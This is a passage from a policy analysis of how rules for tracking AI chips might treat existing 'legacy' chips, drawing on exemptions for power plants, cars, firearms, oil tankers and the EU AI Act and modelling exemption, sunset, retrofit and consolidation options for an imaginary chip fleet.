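CSIS warns that tracking requirements could push customers towards suppliers they see as more neutral. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of concerns that the US could control it through its software. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to benefit, and Chinese chipmakers could too.

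If buyers can buy from someone else, refusing them chips has less effect. Suppose the Malaysian company could buy 4,000 chips from another supplier and earn $6,500 on each instead of $8,000. Losing access to US chips would then cost it $6 million instead of $32 million. Giving up the Chinese customer would cost $7.9 million, so the company would no longer do it, even if its US supplier demanded proof of compliance.

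The usual reply to the concern that owners will switch suppliers is that no supplier outside US control can yet offer an equally good substitute. Transformer describes Huawei as far behind its American competitors in both quality and scale. BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips also makes them a risky choice for a company with American customers. The comparison with the F-35 is weak because European governments can buy other advanced fighters. Owners of Nvidia chips who switched would also have to adapt their software to the new hardware, and they would still have the obligations attached to the chips they already have.

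The reply is convincing for requirements that are easy to meet, such as registering chips or installing free software, because few firms would change supplier to avoid them. It is less convincing for a requirement to give up a major customer, and will become even less so as competing chips improve. A regulator that plans to use future supply as leverage should therefore get existing chips registered soon, while owners still depend on US suppliers.

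## What happened when other fields exempted existing equipment

Legislators have often exempted existing equipment from new rules because making owners change it requires inspectors, penalties and sometimes compensation. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) found such exemptions throughout US law, from pollution limits to building codes, and reviewed economists' research on their effects.

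Exempting existing plants is attractive because building a control into a new plant is usually cheaper than adding it to an old one, and because it seems unfair to change the rules after people have invested. Existing owners can also organise against a rule, which the future owners of unbuilt plants cannot do. Established firms may welcome strict rules for new plants because such rules raise costs for new competitors. That last motive is probably weaker for AI chips, because the five companies that own most of the existing chips also buy most of the new ones.

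### Why exempt equipment stays in use longer

Stavins explains the main drawback with a simple model. A firm buys a machine only if the profits over its life cover its price:

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

NR is what the machine earns each year before maintenance, C(t) is the yearly cost of maintaining it at age t, r is the interest rate, M is the purchase price and T is the machine's working life. Maintenance costs rise with age. In a competitive market, the firm keeps the machine until its yearly maintenance cost equals its yearly earnings, so C(T) = NR.

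If a rule raises the price of new machines only, firms buy fewer of them until earnings per machine rise enough to cover the increase. Higher earnings also make it worth maintaining old machines for longer. If maintenance costs start at zero and rise linearly with age, and interest is ignored, a machine's life is proportional to the square root of the price of a new one. A rule that adds 10 per cent to that price then lengthens the life of old machines by about 5 per cent.

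For AI chips, retirement depends more on falling rents than on rising maintenance costs. If a rule made new chips 10 per cent more expensive, rents would be at most about 10 per cent higher than without it. Technical progress would cancel that out in about three months, because performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year. Even a 50 per cent price increase would delay retirement by only about a year.

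These figures cover only the cost of compliance. An owner who wants to do something that new chips would report or prevent has a much stronger reason to keep old ones.

### Power plants under the Clean Air Act

The best-studied exemption comes from New Source Review, a US programme that dates from the 1970s. New power plants and old plants that undergo a major modification must use the best available pollution controls. Other old plants are exempt. Stavins writes that lawmakers presumably expected old plants to close and cleaner ones to replace them.

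Many old plants that were exempted from pollution rules stayed open. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compared boilers under different sulphur dioxide rules and found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent. These figures imply that the yearly retirement rate fell from 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. At those rates, about 15 per cent of exempt boilers would retire over ten years, compared with 34 per cent of non-exempt ones. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. By a rough calculation, the additional sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

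Earlier studies found that the exemption delayed replacement, but they reached different conclusions about the harm. Stavins describes one by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that regulation had increased the age of power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983. But in most of their results, older plants did not pollute significantly more. Stavins suggests that this may be because coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so newer plants were not necessarily cleaner. The pollution finding is not reassuring about legacy chips, because they lack the new controls however efficient they are.

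The exemption also changed how companies used their plants. Coal plants built after 1977 had to run scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Scrubbers cost so much to operate that many older plants were cheaper to run. Stavins cites a 1993 study by Stanton which found that, as expected, utilities ran their new plants less and their old ones more.

An operator with both old and new AI chips could do the same thing more easily. It would only need to change the software that assigns jobs to servers, so that any work it didn't want metered or reported ran on the exempt old chips. Those chips could therefore run a much larger share of the most sensitive work than their share of computing capacity would suggest.

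The rule on major modifications created a different problem, because an owner who improved an old plant risked losing the exemption. In 1999, the government began enforcement actions against several utilities, accusing them of passing off major upgrades as routine maintenance. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that stricter enforcement reduced investment at the plants most at risk of losing their exemptions. Critics had feared that this loss of investment would increase pollution, but the paper found no discernible effect on emissions.

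Chip rules that take effect on a sale or move similarly discourage owners from selling or moving their chips. This might help a regulator, because a chip census stays accurate for longer if chips stay where they are. Ending an exemption when the owner updates a chip's firmware would be a mistake, because it would discourage updates that add controls.

Power plants are a poor guide to how long the problem would last, because they run for decades and their number changes slowly, whereas new AI chips quickly outnumber old ones. Chips are also far easier to move, so the owner of an exempt chip can sell it to whoever values the exemption most, while an exempt boiler is useful only to somebody who wants electricity at that site. Such sales are easier to monitor because ownership is concentrated, as long as the five largest owners keep their chips or report who buys them.

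### Cars and the used market

Cars show how an exemption can temporarily make things worse. In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht studied strict new US exhaust limits that applied only to cars built from 1981 onwards. The limits made new cars more expensive, so some drivers bought used cars instead, which raised used car prices. Owners repair a broken car if the repair costs less than the difference between the car's working value and its scrap value, so higher used prices kept old, dirty cars on the road.

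According to Stavins, Gruenspecht estimated that the limits reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 per cent over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 per cent higher for the first four years than they would have been without the limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 per cent higher. Nitrogen oxides fell from the start. After six years, all three were lower, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5 per cent and hydrocarbons were 15 per cent below the levels expected without the limits.

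Gruenspecht also modelled a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car and found that it would produce cleaner air than either the actual rule or no rule. A regulator could pay owners to scrap old chips too. At the resale values Luria expects after three to four years, buying 5,000 H100s would cost between $12.5 million and $19 million. Rental prices rose in 2026, so the cost could be higher. Some of the money would also go to owners who were about to scrap their chips anyway.

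Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how much used car prices affect scrapping. Because repair costs can affect both prices and scrapping rates, they used changes in petrol prices, which change the value of efficient used cars relative to inefficient ones. Using US registration and price data, they found that when a used car's value rises by 10 per cent, the rate at which owners scrap that type of car falls by about 7 per cent. They calculated that 13 to 16 per cent of the fuel savings expected from efficiency standards for new cars would be lost because used cars would stay on the road longer.

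Nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI chips, but the car figure gives a sense of scale. Suppose owners retire 9 per cent of legacy chips each year, and retirement responds to prices as strongly as car scrapping does. A 10 per cent increase in the price of used chips would lower the retirement rate to about 8.4 per cent, and 77 per cent of the chips would survive three years instead of 75 per cent. If used prices doubled, about 84 per cent would survive. The response could well be weaker, because some failed chips cannot be repaired at any price.

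The period in which a rule does more harm than good should also be shorter for chips. Jacobsen and van Benthem note that 94 per cent of US cars are more than a year old. When AI chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, only 40 per cent of it is more than a year old. If a chip rule reduced sales by 5 per cent, the top of Gruenspecht's range for cars, legacy chips would make up 41 per cent of capacity after one year instead of 40 per cent.

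### Firearms made before the cutoff

Owners and manufacturers can also act before a rule starts. From 13 September 1994, the US assault weapons ban prohibited certain semi-automatic guns with military-style features and most magazines holding more than ten rounds. It exempted those made before that date, which people could still buy and sell. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) reports estimates of more than 1.5 million exempt guns and at least 25 million exempt magazines.

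Manufacturers increased production while Congress was debating the ban. The table shows how US production changed between two-year periods. The figures after 1994 for assault pistols and AR-15-type rifles are mainly for modified versions that the ban allowed.

| Type of gun | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault pistols | +69% | −80% | −35% |
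| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |
| AR-15-type rifles | +81% | −51% | +156% |
| All rifles | +22% | +8% | +18% |

Production and prices are indirect evidence of stockpiling, but both suggest that buyers expected a shortage. Assault rifle prices rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995, then returned to their old level in 1996. Koper and colleagues conclude that the extra production was enough to meet speculative demand. Handgun magazines stayed scarce for longer and still cost nearly 80 per cent more in 1998 than in 1993.

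The exempt stock of magazines also kept growing after the cutoff, because companies could import old magazines. They brought in almost 4.8 million between 1994 and 2000, and had permission to import 47.2 million. Importers had to certify that the magazines predated the ban, but US officials had no reliable way to check.

The ban had mixed results. In the six cities that Koper and colleagues studied, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17 to 72 per cent. The use of other guns with large magazines stayed level or rose until at least the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues attribute this mainly to the huge exempt stock and the imports. By 2002 and 2003, large magazines had become less common among all the guns that police recovered in Baltimore, but not among those used in violent crimes. The ban expired in September 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *Semiautomatic Assault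 Weapons Ban*), before the exempt stock had time to run down.

A chip rule announced a year before its cutoff would give buyers a similar reason to order early. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new US export controls. New controls that October blocked such sales before most of the chips were due for delivery. Those companies were worried about losing access to chips altogether, so their orders don't show how many buyers would rush to avoid a location check.

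Stockpiling chips is more expensive than stockpiling gun magazines. A magazine made in 1994 works as well as a new one, but a buyer who gets chips a year early pays about 49 per cent more for the same computing performance. Chipmakers also can't increase production as easily as gunmakers did, because memory and advanced packaging limit their output. If a rush still raised sales in the last year before the cutoff by 10 per cent, the legacy stock would be about 6 per cent larger, assuming growth continued at its recent rate.

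The imported magazines point to a more serious risk. If a rule exempts chips by manufacture date, owners can keep importing exempt chips for years. Serial numbers and makers' records should at least make false dates easier to detect. Legislators drafting the gun ban dropped a requirement to register later sales of exempt guns. A chip registry would need a similar requirement to track where exempt chips go.

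### Oil tankers and a fixed end date

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act required new tankers to have double hulls but let existing single-hulled tankers keep working in US waters until set dates, which depended on each ship's size, age and design.

The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reproduces the schedule for phasing out single-hulled tankers. Those of 5,000 to 15,000 gross tons had to stop operating at 36 years old from 1999, at 35 from 2000 and at 25 from 2005. Ships with a double bottom or double sides, which gave part of the protection of a full double hull, could operate for five years longer. The National Academies note that ships with neither feature would be excluded from 2010 and the rest by 2015. Single-hulled ships could use deepwater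 ports and offshore transfer areas until 2015.

Starting in 1996, existing ships had to follow operating rules, but according to the National Academies, they needed no new structural protection before their end dates. Neither the Act nor the regulations specified whether adding only double sides or a double bottom would give a ship a later end date, so some owners asked the U.S. Coast Guard.

Old power plants stayed open longer, but many tanker owners planned to retire their ships early. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO says replacement of US single-hull tankers unlikely* describes a study by what is now the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. Most owners told the agency they would withdraw ships before the deadlines and wait before ordering replacements. The industry had more ships than it needed, and freight rates were too low to justify new ones. A fixed end date probably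 also encouraged early retirement, because expensive repairs are less worthwhile on a ship with only a few years left.

The long transition left time for accidents. In 2004, the single-hulled Athos I struck a submerged anchor in the Delaware River and caused a large spill, according to NOAA, the US ocean agency. An accident can also end an exemption early. After the tanker Prestige broke up and sank in November 2002, Spain and France acted on their own against single-hulled tankers, and the European Commission adopted a new phase-out schedule, according to a Senate Commerce Committee hearing.

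Helton (2014) points out in *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* that the last exempt ships were at the end of their working lives when the 2015 deadline arrived. The deadline therefore removed few ships that would have kept sailing for long. AI chips have much shorter lives, so a 25-year schedule like the tankers' would be nearly the same as a permanent exemption. A deadline for chips would have to come within a few years to make much difference.

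A sunset would also be harder to enforce for chips than for oil tankers. A tanker delivering oil to the United States must enter US waters, where the Coast Guard can find and inspect it. A chip in Malaysia can serve customers in the United States or China remotely. Barred tankers could still trade in countries with later deadlines. Legacy chips could likewise move to countries without a sunset, but they could keep serving their old customers from there.

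### AI models already on the European market

The EU has applied a similar exemption to AI. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet obligations that newer models had to meet from the start, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The 2024 text also exempts high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if they predate the high-risk rules and their design doesn't change significantly. This exemption has no end date, except for systems used by public authorities.

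The test for high-risk systems resembles the test for major modifications to power plants and could have a similar effect. A developer might delay a significant improvement to keep the exemption, even if the improvement would make the system safer. It is too early for evidence that developers have done this or that they hurried to release models before the cutoff.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also make allowances for older AI models. Developers do not have to retrain these models if they cannot correct what they did in the past, or reconstruct information about training data if that would be disproportionately difficult, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. Owners of A100 chips would be in a similar position if a rule required attestation, which the A100 cannot provide. Regulators could still require them to report that they have the chips and explain which controls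 the chips lack.

An exempt legacy chip can do only a fixed amount of work, however many customers want it, but a developer can run an exempt model on any number of chips, including new ones. Use of the model can therefore keep growing until the exemption ends.

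## Choosing what to exempt and for how long

A rule that exempts legacy chips has to specify which ones and for how long. The best choice depends on where the chips are, so we can compare the options using an imaginary fleet with a capacity of 1,000,000 H100e at the cutoff. Ten large sites hold 70,000 H100e each, or 700,000 in total. Another 200,000 are in 200 clusters averaging 1,000 each, and the last 100,000 are in small or unknown holdings. The total stock doubles every year, all new chips comply with the rule, and 10 per cent of the remaining legacy chips retire each year. After two years, 810,000 H100e of legacy chips remain in a total stock of 4 million H100e.

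### Exempting every legacy chip

A permanent exemption is the easiest rule to run, because nobody has to find the old chips, inspect them or pay their owners. Gomes, who would accept years of partial coverage, warns that high compliance costs can push users towards hardware outside the regime, which is another reason to be lenient.

Dilution reduces the fleet's uncovered share to 9 per cent after three years, but the ten large sites each still have about 51,000 working legacy H100e. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects a permanent exemption, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share.

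The clearest sign that an exemption is failing would be used legacy chips selling for more than compliant chips of the same speed and age, because that would mean buyers are paying to avoid the controls. It would also be a bad sign if a few large sites kept repairing chips that their competitors had replaced.

### Exemptions that end with an event

An exemption can last until the owner sells or moves the chip. Owners who keep their chips in place have no new costs, and the regulator deals with the others when they want the sale or move to go through. If 10 per cent of the exempt chips lose their exemption this way each year, 656,000 H100e will still be exempt after two years.

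Owners can avoid this rule by selling the company that owns the chips or by leasing the chips out for the rest of their working lives. The rule should therefore treat a long lease or a change in control of the owner as a sale. If recorded sales drop sharply after the cutoff while leases and takeovers increase, owners are probably avoiding the rule in these ways.

Another option is to exempt a chip until its use changes. The US remote access rule does this for many chips abroad. This leaves harmless users alone, however large their clusters. But AI chips switch between jobs all day, so the exemption means little unless the owner has declared a specific use at the cutoff. An owner that declares only "cloud computing" can start training a model for a new customer without changing its declared use.

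A regulator should be suspicious if an owner's declarations become vaguer with each renewal, or if a cluster supposedly used to answer chatbot questions has network traffic typical of training.

### Exempting small clusters

Exempting clusters below a certain size avoids many inspections. In the imaginary fleet, ten inspections cover 70 per cent of the capacity. Covering the 200 clusters adds 20 per cent but takes 200 more inspections. The remaining 10 per cent could be in thousands of places. If every small owner had 16 H100s, for example, there would be 6,250 small owners.

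A fixed size limit becomes less protective as algorithms improve. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two years. Aarne and Petrie would let an international body tighten its limit on clusters of uncontrolled chips if they prove unexpectedly dangerous or hard to oversee, and relax it if oversight works well. Owners of small clusters could then lose their exemption at any time, so the regulator should announce in advance when it will review the limit.

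If owners were evading the limit, the registry would show an unusual number of clusters just below it. For example, if the limit is 1,000 H100e and 30 owners report between 950 and 999 while only two report between 1,000 and 1,050, some of the 30 have probably split their clusters or left chips out of their reports. Purchases of small batches of chips by related companies are another warning sign.

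### Ending the exemption on a fixed date

A sunset gives owners time to earn back what they paid and to plan replacements. Its main weakness is that every surviving legacy chip stays uncovered until the deadline. With a two-year sunset, the fleet still has 900,000 uncovered H100e after one year and 810,000 on the last day. Owners also have two years to lobby for an extension or to send their chips to a country without a deadline.

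Contracts can show well in advance whether owners expect the exemption to end on schedule. Owners expect an extension if they are borrowing against legacy chips on terms that run past the end date, or renting them out past that date for uses that will by then be forbidden. Rising exports of used chips in the final months suggest that owners expect the deadline to hold but plan to avoid it.

A regulator may hesitate to shut down a hospital's computing all at once, and owners know that. Gomes proposes that governed chips that miss a compliance check should lose some of their capability instead of shutting down immediately. Legacy chips have no built-in way to enforce this, but a sunset could take effect in similar steps. For example, the owner of a cluster that misses the deadline might first have to disconnect the fast links between its servers, then switch the cluster off six months later.

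### Retrofitting, moving or buying the chips

A retrofit brings legacy chips under control while they keep working. The ten large sites are the obvious place to start. If their owners retrofit 90 per cent of the capacity there, 630,000 H100e come under the rule and 370,000 do not. After two years, retirement reduces the uncovered amount to 300,000, or 7.5 per cent of the stock. This approach fails if owners later disable the control or if many chips are too old to support it. In either case, the regulator would see growing numbers of chips that stop responding, waiver requests, and servers that have supposedly been awaiting repair for months.

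Moving chips to a monitored site suits clusters too small to justify their own inspectors. The host site supplies the cameras, meters and guards, so the chips need no special features. The main risk is losing chips on the way, but comparing the serial numbers recorded at departure and arrival would reveal any that went missing.

A buyback can reach owners whom inspectors cannot find, because the owners come forward. The draft agreement puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, buying all 100,000 H100e in small or unknown holdings would cost $3.1 billion, although used chips should be cheaper. But people who want chips for a forbidden purpose will not sell them, and a generous offer may attract worthless chips or imports. The government should therefore measure success by how many missing serial numbers the programme accounts for. If it buys 50,000 chips but accounts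 for only 5,000 missing serial numbers, the buyback is failing.

### The consolidation plan

The most ambitious published plan for legacy chips combines a very low size limit with retrofits, relocation and compensation. It is part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also let the governing council limit chip production, so new chips might not reduce the old ones' share of the total.

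The plan applies to every "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. At 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The plan therefore exempts smaller sets, since their owners would find it impractical to reach the banned level. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s.

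Large data centers could stay where they are and stay privately owned. Sites with more than 10,000 H100e would get tamper-evident equipment and continuous monitoring, and their owners could keep using the chips for permitted work, such as running existing models. If inspectors could not secure a site or check how its chips were used, the chips would have to be moved or stay powered off.

Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips into larger monitored facilities, but would keep the chips and use them remotely. The imaginary fleet's 200 clusters average 1,000 H100e, so many of them would have to move. Governments could also buy these small clusters' chips or offer incentives such as subsidised electricity. They could buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent anyone from repairing them and using them elsewhere. The draft gives no default treatment for clusters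 between 1,000 and 10,000 H100e.

Each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A more detailed schedule in an appendix starts with the largest sites:

| Time after the agreement starts | Clusters that authorities should have found and begun monitoring |
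|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e |

In the imaginary fleet, monitoring would start on the first day at the ten large sites, which hold 70 per cent of the capacity. The appendix allows two years to find the smallest covered clusters, but the agreement allows only 120 days. The longer period seems more realistic because, according to the plan's own analysis, clusters below 100 H100s may be quite difficult to find.

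### Objections to consolidation

The first cost is moving the chips. If the fleet's 200,000 H100e in medium-sized clusters were out of use for four weeks, their owners would lose about $270 million in rent at $2 per chip-hour. The chips and their servers would also need about 255 megawatts at their new locations. If the ten large sites took them all, those sites would need roughly 29 per cent more power for computing, plus more for cooling. The draft acknowledges that host facilities may have to expand, which could take much longer than 120 days.

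According to the draft, relocation is not especially burdensome because cloud customers already use distant chips. That argument works well for companies that already train models over the internet, but it is much weaker for the military systems and industrial controls that Gomes mentions, which may have to run without a permanent network connection. Their owners would need an exemption or on-site monitoring.

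Relocation might be temporary. According to the draft, secure mechanisms for monitoring chips remotely will probably take two to five years to develop, and retrofitting them to registered chips could take another one to two. Owners might therefore get their chips back after three to seven years. With 10 per cent of the chips retiring each year, about a quarter to a half would be out of use by then.

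Under the plan, a government could also break the agreement quickly. If it expelled the inspectors and used all ten large sites together at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, it could match the largest known training run in about three weeks. The draft accepts that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. It keeps the chips so that people can continue to use existing AI, and argues that other countries could more easily watch and disable chips in a few known places.

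Consent is a more basic problem. The draft rejects voluntary participation because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Those two countries would initially be the only members of the governing council. Other members could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect once the council agreed to it. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then destroy its covered clusters or hand them over. Countries that never joined would lose access to new chips, and would face sanctions or, as a last resort, military action if they tried to develop superintelligence.

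The draft justifies this pressure by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Someone who accepts that may consider compulsory relocation a small burden by comparison. But the argument gives little support to a government that only wants to stop smuggling or keep a rival from renting chips. The draft also says that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

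### The fleet under each option

The table shows how many legacy H100e remain uncovered under each option, with their share of the whole stock in brackets. It assumes that owners retrofit or move 90 per cent of the capacity they are required to, and that they finish within a year, except under the sunset, where they act at the deadline. The sunset has no effect on the small or unknown holdings. Any chips that the government buys go to monitored sites.

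| Option | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | 900,000 (45%) | 810,000 (20%) | 729,000 (9.1%) |
| Exempt until use changes (5% a year) | 855,000 (43%) | 731,000 (18%) | 625,000 (7.8%) |
| Exempt until sold or moved (10% a year) | 810,000 (41%) | 656,000 (16%) | 531,000 (6.6%) |
| Two-year sunset | 900,000 (45%) | 154,000 (3.8%) | 139,000 (1.7%) |
| Retrofit the ten large sites, exempt the rest | 333,000 (17%) | 300,000 (7.5%) | 270,000 (3.4%) |
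| Retrofit the large sites, move the 200 clusters | 171,000 (8.6%) | 154,000 (3.8%) | 139,000 (1.7%) |
| The same, and buy half of the small holdings | 126,000 (6.3%) | 113,000 (2.8%) | 102,000 (1.3%) |

Under a permanent exemption, the share of compute that the rules don't cover falls by four-fifths between the first and third years, but the amount of uncovered compute falls by only a fifth. A regulator that reports only the share will therefore seem to be making progress even if it does nothing.

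In the first year, the sunset leaves more than five times as much uncovered as the plan that moves the clusters, but after two years both leave the same amount. A sunset is therefore a poor choice if the danger is near, but a reasonable one if owners need time to prepare and the regulator is confident it can enforce the deadline.

After a retrofit of the large sites, more than half of the capacity left uncovered is in the 200 clusters. Moving 90 per cent of those clusters' capacity would reduce uncovered capacity by another 146,000 H100e by the second year, while full compliance at the large sites would reduce it by only 57,000. Once most of the large sites have complied, the clusters offer the bigger gain, though they involve many more owners.

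### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the uncovered amounts after 24 months.

| Assumption | Permanent exemption | Retrofit the ten large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 810,000 (20%) | 300,000 (7.5%) |
| Stock doubles every two years | 810,000 (41%) | 300,000 (15%) |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 810,000 (13%) | 300,000 (4.8%) |
| Owners retrofit only half of the large sites' capacity | 810,000 (20%) | 527,000 (13%) |
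| 100,000 extra H100e bought early for large sites | 891,000 (22%) | 308,000 (7.7%) |
| 100,000 extra H100e bought early for small or unknown holdings | 891,000 (22%) | 381,000 (9.5%) |

Faster growth improves only the share. Better compliance reduces both figures, which makes it the safer thing to rely on.

A compliance target should limit the largest group of uncovered chips as well as the total. If ten sites each hold 70,000 H100e, 90% compliance could mean that nine sites retrofit all their chips and the tenth refuses, or that every site leaves out a tenth of its chips. In the first case, the 70,000 uncovered H100e are in one place and could match the largest known training run in about seven months. In the second, each site has 7,000 uncovered H100e and would need almost six years. The refusal is more dangerous but easy to see, whereas finding 7,000 omitted chips at each of ten sites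 takes careful inspection.

The last two rows assume that early buyers purchase fewer chips later, so the stock still reaches 4 million. The uncovered amount rises by 3 per cent if the extra chips go to large sites, where the retrofit reaches most of them, and by 27 per cent if they go to small or unknown holdings. A regulator can remove much of the incentive to stockpile by exempting only chips delivered before it announced the rule. It should also ask chipmakers to name unusual buyers during the months before the cutoff.

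### Why linked capacity matters

Any exemption that depends on size needs a definition of a cluster. Counting the chips in each building is simple, but chips in several buildings can train one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. It says violators would probably prefer this method under a ban on large runs, because a single huge site would be too obvious.

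In the imaginary fleet, each of the 200 clusters would need about 40 years to match the largest known run. They could do it in 72 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. Even if slow connections halved their efficiency, they would need less than five months. An exemption for each site with up to 1,000 H100e could therefore exempt a combined system of 200,000 H100e.

BIS had a similar problem with individual chips. In 2023, it added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the agency wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. The remote access rule applies the same idea to linked data centers.

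The draft agreement counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. Inspectors can check the first two conditions by looking at the equipment. The third requires evidence of what the chips are doing, such as traffic records, but it is necessary because slower links can still support some training. At 25 gigabits a second, a 200-gigabyte set of corrections for a large model takes only 64 seconds to send.

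An operator can connect two groups of servers in the same building much faster than an inspector can return, which is a reason to count all the chips there together. This may seem too strict when the chips belong to unrelated companies renting space, since two companies with ten H100s each would together exceed the draft's limit. A sensible compromise would be to register both groups and require a full retrofit only if somebody links them.

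An exemption can also depend on how the chips are connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of chips (128, for example) with fast internal connections but only enough outside bandwidth to send text answers. The owner of a larger cluster could keep its legacy chips without further controls if it divided them into such groups and let inspectors check the cables. Each group could still train small models, so this arrangement would not satisfy the draft agreement's much lower limit.

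The draft's memory test makes the exemption much smaller for owners of the 80-gigabyte A100, an older chip with as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of its computing capacity. Under that test, 17 of these A100s form a covered cluster, even though they add up to little more than 5 H100e. If only computing capacity counted, an owner could have about 50 of them and still be exempt.

### Split clusters

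A size limit gives owners a reason to divide their clusters. Suppose the limit exempts anything below 1,000 H100e, and each of the 200 clusters has exactly 1,000. If every owner moves one eight-chip server to another building and disconnects it, all 200 clusters become exempt. The exempt capacity triples from 100,000 to 300,000 H100e, even though the owners moved less than 1 per cent of their chips.

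The draft agreement forbids owners from splitting clusters or rotating chips between sites to escape the rule. But it is hard to prove why an owner moved a server. A regulator could avoid that question by judging each cluster by its largest linked capacity in the year before the rule was announced. An owner that really was downsizing could apply to have its cluster reassessed once it showed where the other chips went.

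Common ownership can also reveal split clusters, but it should not be the only test. Two small clusters with the same owner may be unconnected, and ten independent owners may all rent to the same customer.

### Clusters with old and new chips

The rule needs to specify which chips in a mixed cluster count towards the limit. Suppose an owner links 800 H100e of exempt legacy chips to 5,000 H100e of new ones. If the limit of 1,000 H100e applies only to legacy chips, the old ones stay exempt even though the cluster totals 5,800 H100e. If it applies to all the chips, the old ones lose their exemption. Counting all the chips is safer because one job can use both groups. It may lead some owners to delay buying compliant chips, so they should have a few months after linking the chips to retrofit the old ones.

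Good records from the new chips don't make up for missing records from the old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips have done and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. If a site has 3,000 new chips that can verify their work and 2,000 legacy H100s that cannot, all the legacy chips' hours are unexplained. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The operator would have to keep them switched off, limit their network links or let inspectors check their work in another way.

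New chips could also be designed not to connect to old ones. The same paper discusses adding a secure processor that controls which other chips an AI chip can communicate with. That would keep old chips out of new clusters, but an owner that wanted to expand an existing cluster would have to run two separate systems.

Repairs can create unplanned mixed clusters. If 10 per cent of the chips fail each year and owners replace them with compliant chips of the same model, 57 per cent of eight-chip servers will contain at least one new chip after a year. Ending a whole server's exemption over one new chip would discourage owners from using compliant spares, but extending the exemption to the new chip would let them renew an exempt cluster one part at a time.

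It is better to attach the exemption to each chip's serial number and end it when that chip fails. The draft agreement counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner cannot use the broken chip's serial number to pass off a newer chip as exempt.
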